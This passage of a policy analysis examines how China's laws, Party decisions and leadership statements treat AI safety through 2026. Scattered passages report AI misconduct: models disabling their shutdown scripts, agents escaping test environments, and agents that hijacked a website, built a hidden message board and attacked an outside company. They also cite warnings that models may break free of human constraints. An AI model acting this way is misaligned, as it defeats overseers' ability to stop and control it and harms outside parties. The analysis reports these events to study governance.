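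This is a reasonable way to regulate biased hiring software, where a mistake leads to complaints and the government can amend the rule. It is poorly suited to frontier risk, because a city can't learn much by waiting for a catastrophe, and the developer of a dangerous model may be in another province.

Officials also seem to see the law largely as industrial policy. At a press conference in May, a vice-minister of justice listed it under scientific and technological innovation, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026). Zhi would also put innovation first, and thinks new rules are most lacking on the flow of data, algorithms and computing power. Zhi's other priorities for the next three to five years are legal liability, global governance, and a higher legal rank for algorithm filing and security assessment. A higher rank would give the existing reviews more authority,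 but wouldn't by itself make them test for anything new.

### The statement of 3 November 2026

On 31 July the spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that it would speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the commission's innovation and high-tech department, said that China would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

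Much of this repeated the State Council's plan from May, often in the same words, so the promise of speed is weak evidence of a new decision. The life-cycle standards are more interesting because an AI system's life cycle starts with research and training. Standards that covered all of it would apply to models before their release, which the Interim Measures do not. But Wang gave no date and did not say whether the standards would be mandatory.

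Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). To make compliance easier, companies would get transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes for their industries. Compulsory disclosure would probably help more with frontier risk than anything else in the statement, because a company can report that an agent escaped its test environment without first solving the hard problem of testing for such behaviour.

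The agency clearly had the incidents of 2026 in mind. Wang mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world and said that a Chinese model had helped to deal with one of them, according to Sina Finance's live report of the press conference (2026). Wang also called for countries to cooperate on vulnerability reports, early warnings and emergency response. Here *anquan* does include unintended harm from AI systems. Three days later the legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. At the same meeting it adopted a law on cross-border corruption that it had reviewed in August, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, which shows that it can legislate quickly once it has a draft.

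Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026) describes the next AI text to appear, a set of twelve measures that the National Data Administration proposed on 26 November to get more data into AI training and use. They include a mechanism to control risks from the output of AI companies' systems, but their main aim is to help the industry.

### Ethics review, which starts before release

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, apply to research even if it never leads to a public product. The science ministry issued them with nine other bodies, including the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, whose involvement is rare for an AI-related text. The Measures are a ministerial notice and get most of their legal force from the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress.

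A university, institute or company that does AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. The committee decides whether a project may go ahead. For work on algorithms and models, it must consider whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and whether there is a sound plan for emergencies.

Some projects need a second review by outside experts, which a local or sector authority arranges. The list of such projects has three AI items:

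- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to *anquan* or personal health

The third item comes closer than any other Chinese rule to a check on autonomous AI before release. Its reach depends on which settings count as having *anquan* risks. A surgical robot qualifies. An agent that a company uses to write code or train other models might also qualify if officials read *anquan* as including cybersecurity, but the company could argue that office work isn't a risky setting. The list also sets no threshold for computing power or capability, so a laboratory that trains a very strong general model without a specific use in mind could reasonably conclude that it needs no outside review.

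The experts' task is also broad, and the measures don't require them to test whether a system deceives its evaluators or resists shutdown. The experts can skip projects already under a state approval procedure that checks for compliance with ethical requirements.

There is little sign of enforcement so far. No Chinese developer seems to have been publicly punished for training a model without a review, although a quiet order to stop a project would probably never become public. A committee inside the organisation that wants to do the research makes the first decision. The industry ministry has since drafted measures specifically for AI ethics. In August 2026, nearly three years after the earlier measures took effect, the government was still building the system to apply them. A vice-minister said that month that several cities were being organised to carry out ethics reviews, according to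 *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

### How long each concern has taken

Deepfakes are a good example of a content risk, and help with weapons of a frontier risk.

| | Deepfakes | Help with chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Early official mention | December 2020, Party outline | March 2024, TC260's test document |
| Specific binding rule | November 2022 | None by December 2026 |
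| Time taken | 23 months | 33 months so far |

The length of the wait depends on the starting date. The count for deepfakes could begin earlier, but a 2019 rule on online audio and video already required labels on some of them, so the wait was hardly longer than the table suggests. Alternatively, both counts could begin on 9 September 2024, when TC260 released the first Framework, which covers both unlabelled AI content and weapons. The labelling rules were in force within a year of that date, but after twenty-seven months developers still have no specific duty to check whether their models help people make weapons.

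Part of the gap comes from precedent and technical difficulty rather than priorities. The CAC had already required labels under its 2022 rule, and checking for a label is far easier than testing whether a model can help with weapons. Sheehan and Singer say that China's evaluation system for frontier risks lags behind the American one.

Still, technical difficulty explains the lack of a good weapons test much better than it explains the lack of any rule, because a first rule wouldn't need mature tests. The government could require developers to report dangerous results, or to keep certain data out of training, as TC260 has recommended since 2024. It can also make companies follow imprecise rules, as it did when it required them to judge what content goes against "core socialist values".

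The longer China goes without a binding rule on weapons tests, the stronger the evidence that the state is not worried, though the effect is modest. The earlier illustration gave a worried state a 30% chance of having issued such a rule and an indifferent one 3%. After three years of warnings in official documents, a reader might raise the first figure to 50%. The lack of a rule would then lower the estimated probability that the state is worried from 25% to about 15%, instead of 19%. The difference is small because even worried governments can be slow to act.

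How quickly concern about loss of control became binding depends on whether ethics review counts. The science ministry's expert committee called for AI to stay under human control in September 2021, and ethics review of highly autonomous systems began 27 months later, about as long as it took for deepfake rules. But that review relies on a committee's judgement and sets no limit on what a system may do. If only a rule on AI that evades human control counts, China has gone more than five years without one.

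## The Third Plenum decision of July 2024

In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for supervision of AI safety in one clause of a 50-page decision. The Committee outranks the regulators, standards committees and legislature that produced most of the documents discussed so far. Analysts still disagree about what the clause means.

### Why officials take a plenum decision seriously

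A plenum is a full meeting of the Central Committee. Each committee serves five years and holds one or two plenums a year. In *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) ranks plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leaders think. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that focuses on AI safety. A committee's third plenum usually concerns economic reform, according to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee* (2024). The third plenum in 1978 began China's "reform and opening up".

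The 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 18 July. Its main document is titled a "decision" (决定) in Chinese and a "resolution" in the official English version, the CPC Central Committee's *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024). Xi Jinping chaired the drafting group, with three other members of the Politburo Standing Committee as vice chairs, according to *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a client note from the consultancy Hutong Research.

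The last part of the decision makes Party committees at every level responsible for carrying it out in their own regions and departments. They must set tasks and timelines, and each reform must have a competent department in charge. The leadership will inspect progress on the major reforms, and all the reforms must be complete by the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic in 2029.

Officials who want staff or new powers can therefore cite a clause in the decision, and they take a career risk if they ignore one. But the decision contains 300 reforms, according to Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, so a single clause on AI competes with many others.

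### Where AI appears in the decision

Bit Wise finds four mentions of AI:

| Passage | Part of the decision | What the Central Committee wants | Listed alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic industries (item 8) | Economic development | Policies that help the AI industry grow | Aerospace, biomedicine, quantum technology |
| Belt and Road | Opening up | International platforms for cooperation on AI | Energy, taxation, finance |
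| Generative AI (item 40) | Culture | Better mechanisms for developing and managing it | Online content, public opinion, protection of minors |
| AI safety (item 51) | National security | A system of supervision | Disasters, food and drugs, biological risks, cybersecurity |

The last two matter most here. In Chinese and in the official English they are:

- 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制: "improve the mechanisms for developing and managing generative artificial intelligence"
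- 建立人工智能安全监管制度: "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence"

Sheehan translates the second more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The difference matters because "oversight" sounds milder than 监管, which covers both supervising and regulating.

The two clauses also use different verbs. The Central Committee wants to "improve" (完善) the management of generative AI but to "establish" (建立) supervision of AI safety. By July 2024 the CAC had been reviewing chatbots for almost a year, so "establish" suggests that the Committee had in mind a new system rather than the existing content review. This is weak evidence, because the Committee might also have used "establish" for a system that simply extended existing reviews to other kinds of AI.

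The generative AI clause is clearly about content. It appears in item 40, in the part on culture, between items on cultural services and international communication. The rest of item 40 is about managing the internet, including closer coordination between media management and online public opinion.

The AI safety clause comes at the end of item 51, after emergency command, disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drug safety, biological risks and cybersecurity. The official English heading translates 公共安全 as "public security", which may make foreign readers think of the police. "Public safety" would describe the contents better. Sheehan concludes from the clause's placement that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to disasters or epidemics. Sheehan is confident that they did not mean AI-generated content, since item 40 deals with that.

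The neighbouring items support this reading. Item 50 covers the national security system as a whole, and item 52 covers social order, including crime and public complaints. If the drafters had seen AI mainly as a source of unrest, item 52 would have been the natural place for it.

The decision mentions cybersecurity in the same sentence as AI safety, so the drafters may have been thinking of hackers who attack AI systems or steal data from them. Such attacks would endanger the public, but in a very different way from a model that evades human control.

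The English word "safety" doesn't establish what the Party meant either. The Party's own Institute of Party History and Literature translated the text for the CPC Central Committee, so the word is at least not a foreign misreading. But *anquan* (安全) appears throughout item 51, and the translators varied the English to suit each subject. For biology they used both words, "biosafety and biosecurity". The most likely meaning for AI is public safety, which the Party treats as one branch of national security.

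The clause sets no limits on whom the system would supervise. The Interim Measures cover only services for the public, but this system could in principle also cover unreleased models and those that the state runs itself. The Central Committee gave no sign that it wanted this. The decision mentions AI four times, but not in the part on defence, even though that part calls for forces with "new combat capabilities". Item 50 calls for more use of science and technology to protect national security, without setting limits on that use.

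### What the study guides add

After a major decision, the Party publishes guides that tell members how to understand it. CSIS has published English excerpts from one of them, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Teams at two Party publishers compiled the guide. Study Press belongs to the Propaganda Department, and the Party Building Books Publishing Press belongs to the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. The guide is therefore a good source on how the Party wants members to explain the decision, but neither publisher regulates AI.

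Question 17 presents AI as a driver of growth. It groups AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials as forces transforming industry, and includes it among the fields where China is applying new research faster. Question 22, on supply chains, calls for "independent controllability" (自主可控) in chips, machine tools and basic software, using "controllable" in its supply-chain sense.

Other guidance for Party members went much further on safety. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) quotes a study guide for officials that Xi is said to have edited personally. The guide tells them to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety", ties AI to "the fate of all mankind" and calls for regulation before harm occurs. Ng describes study materials, edited by Xi and other top leaders, that also stress prevention and speak well of the EU's AI legislation,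 the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. The material they describe may not be the *100 Questions*, since CSIS credits that book to the publishers' teams.

The passage on prevention is better evidence of concern than most official statements about safe AI, because it tells Chinese officials to give something up. The praise for foreign safety efforts is also unlikely to be diplomatic, because it appears in a book for Party members. The line about the fate of mankind is weaker evidence, because similar words had appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative nine months earlier.

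Sheehan found mixed signals in the follow-up texts. One official explainer mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not the extreme risks that worry many AI safety researchers. An op-ed in the *People's Daily* came closer to addressing those risks, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

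### Three readings of the decision

Many foreign analysts took the clause as a sign that AI safety had risen on the Party's agenda. In a first reaction quoted by Bit Wise, Sheehan called it the clearest indication yet that such concerns "have reached top CCP leadership" and that the leaders intended to act. A month later, Sheehan wrote more cautiously that it was still unclear which risks the leaders had in mind or what they would do about them. The Economist considered the clause Xi's clearest signal so far that he took warnings of catastrophe seriously.

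China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, agreed that AI safety had moved up the agenda quickly, but noted that the decision had few specifics. It traced the idea of a supervisory system to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. If that is right, the Party took an idea from a text about international governance and made it an instruction to its own officials, with a deadline.

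Hutong Research reached the opposite conclusion the day after the text came out, arguing that Beijing still saw AI governance mainly as a matter of content and that regulators were applying their internet controls to AI out of habit. This describes the CAC's rules up to 2024 well. But Hutong Research based its reading of the decision on item 40 and did not discuss the AI safety clause. Its argument shows that concern about content continued, which nobody disputes, but does not settle whether the Party had added a second concern.

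The leaders may also have had nothing very definite in mind and written a general formula for ministries to fill in. One way to test this is to compare what different people in the Chinese system thought the decision required.

The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed it in an interview with the state news agency on 12 August 2024, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* summarises. That December, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank close to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the scholar called AI safety a key area of work for the next five years because of the plenum decision. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*, by the economists Zhang and Li (2025), discusses how to build the new system.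 Its English title uses "Security" where the Party's translators chose "safety".

| Who | When | What they emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang, CAC | August 2024 | Leaked personal data, false information, intellectual property; standards for safety tests and emergency response |
| *People's Daily* op-ed | Summer 2024 | Safety technology for frontier models |
| CICIR essay | December 2024 | Help with weapons of mass destruction, AI cyberattacks, China falling behind |
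| Zhang and Li | January 2025 | Managing AI's risks, and removing institutional obstacles to growth |

Each of the four stressed what their own institution already cared about. Zhuang's list of harms is almost the same as the one officials gave for the Interim Measures in 2023, though one would expect such a list in an interview about cyberspace. The CICIR essay covered catastrophic misuse but did not explicitly discuss loss of control. It also treated slow development as a security risk in itself. If the leaders had privately sent out a precise definition of AI safety, the four would probably have had more in common.

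Sheehan is probably right about the kind of danger the leaders had in mind, because the clause's placement is hard to explain otherwise. But the leaders seem to have chosen only the category, public safety, and left others to decide what it covers. So the clause was a real change in the Party's priorities, but vague enough that a ministry could satisfy it with work it was already doing.

### AI in the national emergency plan

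AI has since appeared in China's disaster planning, as one would expect if its placement in item 51 was deliberate. On 25 February 2025 the government released a revised National Emergency Response Plan, replacing a 2005 version. The plan covers how the authorities prevent, respond to and recover from major disasters. According to Concordia AI, the plan's section on risks that need monitoring lists AI safety with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and abnormal events in finance.

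Three days later the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. It put AI under public security, together with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, nearly the same list as in item 51. It also called for "preemptive prevention" in all these fields.

The emergency plan is stronger evidence than another speech would be, because the state uses it to organise its own work. A government that cared only about what chatbots say would have little reason to list AI beside animal epidemics. But Chinese emergency law also covers "social security incidents" such as riots, so an official could use the plan against a panic caused by a fake video as well as an attack with an engineered virus.

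The plan may also cover more than the rules for companies do. Officials have to respond to an emergency whoever caused it, so the plan could apply to an accident with a state laboratory's model, which the rules on public-facing services would not cover.

Its practical effect depends on details that the list doesn't provide. Officials detect floods and epidemics through gauges, laboratories and reporting duties. To monitor AI in the same way, they would need to know what counts as an AI emergency, who has to report one and who can order a system shut down. Monitoring is also less useful for AI than for floods, because an agent that escapes its developer's control may do most of its damage before an official hears of it. A test before release might catch the problem earlier.

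### Has anyone been put in charge?

The decision tells officials to name a responsible department for each reform, so the simplest test of the AI safety clause is whether a department has been put in charge of it. As of December 2026, the leadership does not seem to have publicly given any body overall responsibility for supervising AI safety.

In August 2024 Sheehan told The Economist that China would probably create an AI safety institute like those in Britain and the United States. In an article the same month, Sheehan wrote that a new body faced obstacles because several parts of the state wanted to lead on AI governance and it would need broad agreement among them. The Economist described a turf war. The industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners favoured faster development. Most security officials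 worried more about falling behind the United States.

Several organisations have since appeared that could be mistaken for the missing supervisor:

| Organisation | Started | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory | 8 July 2024 | City research body, set up a week before the plenum |
| Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance | 3 September 2024 | City research body |
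| Industry ministry's AI standards committee, with a safety working group | December 2024 | Writes industry standards, in parallel with TC260 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Network of universities, laboratories and think tanks with an unclear role inside China |

The association has attracted the most attention abroad because it describes itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper calls its launch a critical data point on China's changing debate about AI safety. But its founders announced it at an international summit in Paris. The association claimed government backing, though Concordia AI noted that no government representative had publicly endorsed it. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Unlike the English name, it puts development before safety,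 and it describes a research network rather than a regulator.

The Party may not want a single supervisor. The word 制度 in the clause means a system of rules or institutions, not an agency, so ministries could build the system from powers they already have. Later texts also suggest this. On 28 October 2025, the legislature adopted a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that includes an article on AI (covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). The article calls for stronger 安全监管, the same four characters as in the plenum clause, and assigns the work only to "the state".

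Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that the plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also mostly strengthens existing tools such as algorithm filing and security assessments. The plan adds a call to manage risk over AI's whole life cycle through safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Item 51 called for the same methods, which suggests that the public-safety view of AI has lasted.

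Sharing the work is a problem for frontier risk in particular. It isn't clear whether the CAC, the science ministry or the industry ministry is responsible for a powerful model that a company uses only internally, and none of them would obviously be to blame if the model caused a disaster.

The delay is only moderate evidence that the leaders never meant to appoint anyone. Just under half of the time between the plenum and the October 2029 deadline has passed. If the leaders did plan to name a supervisor by then, and were equally likely to do it in any month, there would still be a 54% chance of no announcement so far. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance of such a plan should now put it at about 35%. That estimate may be too low, because Beijing tends to reorganise its ministries every five years, most recently in 2018 and 2023. If the pattern holds, the next reorganisation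 will come in March 2028, about a year and a half before the deadline.

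## Leadership statements and Party journals, 2025 and 2026

The 2024 plenum decision directed officials to set up AI safety oversight but did not specify which dangers they should look for. Later statements are evidence of what people near the top worry about. Xi spoke about AI risk to the Politburo in April 2025 and to a conference with many foreign guests in July 2026. The minister of state security published an essay on AI in September 2026, and two months later an essay in the Party's theory journal warned that AI could threaten human survival.

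### The Politburo study session of April 2025

Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI on 25 April 2025. His audience was the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials, so diplomacy is a poor explanation for what he said, although the state news agency did publish a summary. The English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), opens with a call to develop AI "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction", then moves immediately to mobilising national resources, self-reliance and practical applications.

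Xi later said that AI brings opportunities China has never had before, and also risks and challenges it has never met before (前所未遇风险挑战). The official Chinese summary then calls for better laws and ethical norms, and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI is *anquan* (安全), reliable and controllable. Elsewhere it calls for AI hardware and software that are 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), meaning free of foreign dependence. The short summary therefore uses "controllable" in two of its three senses.

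The summary doesn't list the risks, which left commentators to fill them in. 张欣's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, an opinion piece for the state-run site Huanqiu, names algorithmic bias, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical lapses "and even" technology getting out of control (失控). Loss of control comes last, as it did in the first version of the Framework.

The session added little on frontier risk. The plenum decision had already called for AI safety oversight, and the national emergency plan had listed AI two months earlier. But the session provided phrases that later speakers quoted, including the one on monitoring, warning and emergency response.

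### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Fifteen months later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which China had combined with a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Much of Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, is an offer to developing countries, including 5,000 places on training courses and seminars and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi also celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

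Near the start Xi put four questions to the audience, which in a fairly literal translation are:

- When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can *anquan* be guaranteed?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
- When the divide keeps widening, how can AI benefit everyone?

The question about thinking machines is unusual for a head of state, and it goes beyond anything in the April summary. Xi didn't answer it directly. It is also broad enough for officials to attach it to almost any subject. For example, in November the People's Daily cybersecurity article *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) opened with the same questions.

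Xi then made four recommendations. One was 强化风险意识，确保安全可控, or in the official English, strengthening "risk-awareness" and ensuring that AI is "secure and controllable". (In a later passage on China's own policies, the English is "safe, secure and controllable".) Here Xi called AI a "trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He said they should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent malicious use, and "ensure that AI is always under human control".

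Here "controllable" clearly includes human control over machines. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had used almost the same words about human control in 2023. In the next sentence, Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American export controls. The Framework also has a passage about foreign restrictions directly after one about dangerous AI.

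Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) explained the passage to Chinese readers two days later. It warns of huge hidden dangers when machines begin to "think independently", but its examples are algorithmic bias, information bubbles and misuse of data, the familiar internet problems that officials had in mind in 2023. It also mentions preventing AI from going out of control and harming human well-being, and quotes Xi, without giving the occasion, on the need for timely improvements to the measures that guard against loss of control (防范失控). The quotation is more direct than anything in the Shanghai speech, but one clause isn't enough to tell which kind of loss of control Xi meant.

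Xi's formula of laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which he used in both April 2025 and July 2026, did reappear in one document. Two months after the July 2026 speech, version 3.0 of the Framework listed the same four items in the same order as its remedy for AI outside human control. It applied Xi's general formula to a specific frontier risk but added little detail.

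### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 Chen published a signed essay in 中国网信, the CAC's magazine, whose readers are mostly officials who manage the internet and data. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the title as 《全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展》, roughly "Build a comprehensive security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development".

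The essay begins with Xi's instructions, including the line from the April study session about keeping the initiative in both developing and governing AI. In the English translation by Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI a new arena for rivalry between major powers. He says innovation is to be the main driving force and security the "baseline requirement", so even the security minister put development first, at least in word order.

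Chen then listed six risks, which the finance portal JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints in Chinese:

| Order | Risk | Chen's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Political security | "Hostile forces" using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up division |
| 2 | Cyberattack | Models that find software flaws in bulk and complete complex hacking tasks |
| 3 | Spying and leaks | Foreign agencies mining data; Chinese users putting secrets into foreign AI products |
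| 4 | Technological monopoly | Entity lists, export controls, closed ecosystems |
| 5 | Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability, laws that lag behind |
| 6 | Warfare | AI for intelligence, targeting and decisions in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran |

In the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke describes Chen's top concern as social stability and notes that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. "Social stability" is slightly too mild, because the first danger Chen lists is to Party rule. Chen wrote that AI-generated rumours directly threaten China's political security, the security of its system and its ideological security.

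The cyberattack item does concern frontier risk, since it warns about what the most capable models can do. It names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, and describes a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. Chen says such models greatly reduce the skill and money an attacker needs, which puts China's critical infrastructure in serious danger. Chen placed this item above spying, the ministry's traditional business.

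None of the six items covers AI that acts outside human direction or a Chinese agency that misuses its own AI. In the items on cyberattack, spying and monopoly, the danger comes largely from abroad, and the item on warfare is about who will control the battlefield rather than what happens if a weapon malfunctions. Chen did admit, under social governance, that China's laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lag behind the technology. Because a minister does not have to concede that, it is a better sign of concern than another promise to keep AI safe.

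The missing item is weaker evidence of the security ministry's views than it seems. On 17 September, four days after Chen's essay, the ministry publicised details of AI agents that had hijacked a website and secretly built an "underground forum", according to the headline of China News Service's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026). That sounds like the July incident at OpenAI, in which agents turned a software cache into a shared message board before attacking an outside company. The ministry evidently thought it useful to warn the public about loss of control, or at least to publicise an American embarrassment.

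### How China received the American warnings

Chen's essay came out in an eventful week for the American AI debate. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies had to slow the growth of their models' abilities. China dismissed this as "fearmongering", according to Thorbecke's column.

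Beijing had reasons to be suspicious of American warnings whether or not they were true. American companies were ahead, and an agreed slowdown could preserve their lead. Chen's complaint about countries that use "national security" as a pretext for technology controls fits this suspicion. An official who shares it could reject American alarm in public and still ask Chinese laboratories to watch for agents that escape. The day after Chen's essay appeared, TC260 published version 3.0 of the Framework, which includes a box on models that disabled their shutdown scripts. This suggests that few of the people involved thought the risks were entirely imaginary.

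Chinese commercial media were freer in what they printed. *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师* (2026), in the magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗), gave a long and mostly sympathetic account of Coxon's resignation and explained the OpenAI incident step by step. Its title quotes the idea that pulling the plug would be no use. *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, was more wary. It called an Anthropic safety leader's 10% estimate of extinction risk a personal prediction and noted that Silicon Valley has a motive to present itself as the only fit guardian of a dangerous technology. But it also said that readers could no longer dismiss the alarm as outsiders' science fiction, because it had come from people who build the models and people whose job is to restrain them.

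These articles show that the censors let Chinese readers see detailed arguments that AI could destroy humanity, while the official line that week was dismissive. The articles are not evidence of state policy.

The American commentator Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, compared fourteen statements on AI risk, most of them from the leaders of American AI companies and well-known researchers. He concluded that China was not writing the same kind of essay. Nearly all the American authors named loss of control as the main danger, and those who did wanted some way to restrict or slow AI development. The Chinese statements gave no dates for when very powerful AI might arrive. Parekh's comparison appeared on 13 September, the same day as Chen's essay, and held up well for two months.

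### The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026

*Qiushi* then published Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article is about the weakness of international AI rules, and its readers are Party officials.

The warning is one sentence in a long paragraph about risks that cross borders. Qing Yuan first describes deepfaked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a war through misjudgement. Then comes the sentence introduced by 更令人警惕的是, "what is even more alarming". In English it amounts to this:

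- Frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象).
- In the course of an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that don't match human expectations.
- There may even be major safety risks that threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

This passage is about machines with goals of their own, so unlike most Chinese official language about AI, it cannot plausibly refer to censorship or chip supplies. The introductory phrase also ranks the danger above deepfakes and attacks on power grids. Qing Yuan describes the present with certainty ("already") but uses "may" for both the future goals and the threat to survival.

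The translation of 智能爆发 is disputable. Writers who discuss the American idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, often use 智能爆炸, which contains the ordinary word for a blast. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (余华莘, 2026) used that term in August when explaining how automated researchers could fit ten years of progress into one. 爆发 is closer to "outbreak" or "burst", and the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take Qing Yuan to mean the looser "intelligence burst". If they are right, the sentence does not commit *Qiushi* to the theory of runaway self-improvement. An earlier passage slightly favours the stronger reading, because it describes advanced agents as showing signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化). Under either translation, Qing Yuan's sentence describes AI with unexpected goals as a possible threat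 to human survival, which is the part that matters most for frontier risk.

Qing Yuan's recommendations are much milder than the warning. The essay calls for safety red lines but doesn't specify any. In the same passage, Qing Yuan also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to release the full value of AI for the economy. Qing Yuan repeats Xi's July wording on human control almost exactly, but never asks anyone to slow down, test models before release or stop AI from improving itself.

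The essay's most concrete proposal directs early cooperation away from frontier risk. Because rival blocs cannot agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan wants countries to start with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. This is sensible diplomacy, but it means that the danger described as most alarming would be among the last to get an international agreement, since the essay counts joint risk assessment among the areas where mistrust is blocking cooperation.

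### How much space each subject gets

A count of the words gives a rough check on these readings. The figures for Xi come from the official English version of his speech, and the others come from the Chinese texts. The figures for Chen cover only the list of six risks, which is all about danger. The table leaves out the April 2025 session because its public record is a summary, not a speech.

| Subject | Xi, July 2026 | Chen's six risks | Qing Yuan |
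|---|---|---|---|
| Political and social stability | 0% | 33% | 2% |
| Foreign pressure, including spying | 2% | 32% | 6% |
| Economic development and help for poorer countries | 30% | 0% | 9% |
| Frontier risk | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Everything else | 67% | 15% | 78% |

Which passages to count toward each percentage is debatable. All of Chen's 20% is about cyberattacks. Xi's 1% covers only the question about thinking machines and the clause on human control; including every general remark about safe and controllable AI would bring it to about 12%. Qing Yuan's 5% includes the attacks on water and power systems and the passage on self-evolving agents. The essay's famous sentence alone is about 75 of some 4,100 characters, or less than 2%. Most of the essay is about slow negotiations, overlapping forums and rules that countries don't enforce.

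A brief mention of a threat to human survival can still be serious, so the space a text gives it is a poor measure of its importance. But the three texts give frontier risk too little space for an official reading them to conclude that it was the leadership's main concern about AI. Xi devotes much more attention to development, Chen to hostile foreigners and Qing Yuan to international institutions.

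### What a pen name in *Qiushi* implies

Qing Yuan (青原) is a pen name, and the byline gives no job or employer. By contrast, Chen signed with a ministerial title, and 邹学庚's *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), an article on *Qiushi*'s website about AI and the Cybersecurity Law, ends by identifying the author as an associate professor at a Beijing university.

Zou's article also shows how the label "*Qiushi*" can mislead. The article first appeared in the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, and the *Qiushi* website reposted it. The site carries a lot of reposted material, which doesn't have the journal's standing. Qing Yuan's essay appeared in the journal itself, in issue 22 of 2026, so the journal's editors chose it for the Central Committee's own publication.

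This suggests that the editors considered the warning acceptable for Party officials to read, and that a group may well have written it, since an individual academic's unusual opinion would more naturally have appeared under the academic's own name. The pen name does not show that Xi or the Politburo read the sentence, that any ministry has to act on it, or that the Party has adopted it as a fixed formula. It also hides the source of the idea, which could have been a technical adviser or a diplomat who wanted a stronger argument for cooperation.

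Much of the essay's language on control is Xi's, but the sentence on human survival is not in the July speech. This is slight evidence that the sentence does not express Xi's own view. It is also slight evidence that including it was a deliberate choice, since repeating Xi would have been safer.

### Strong language, but whose?

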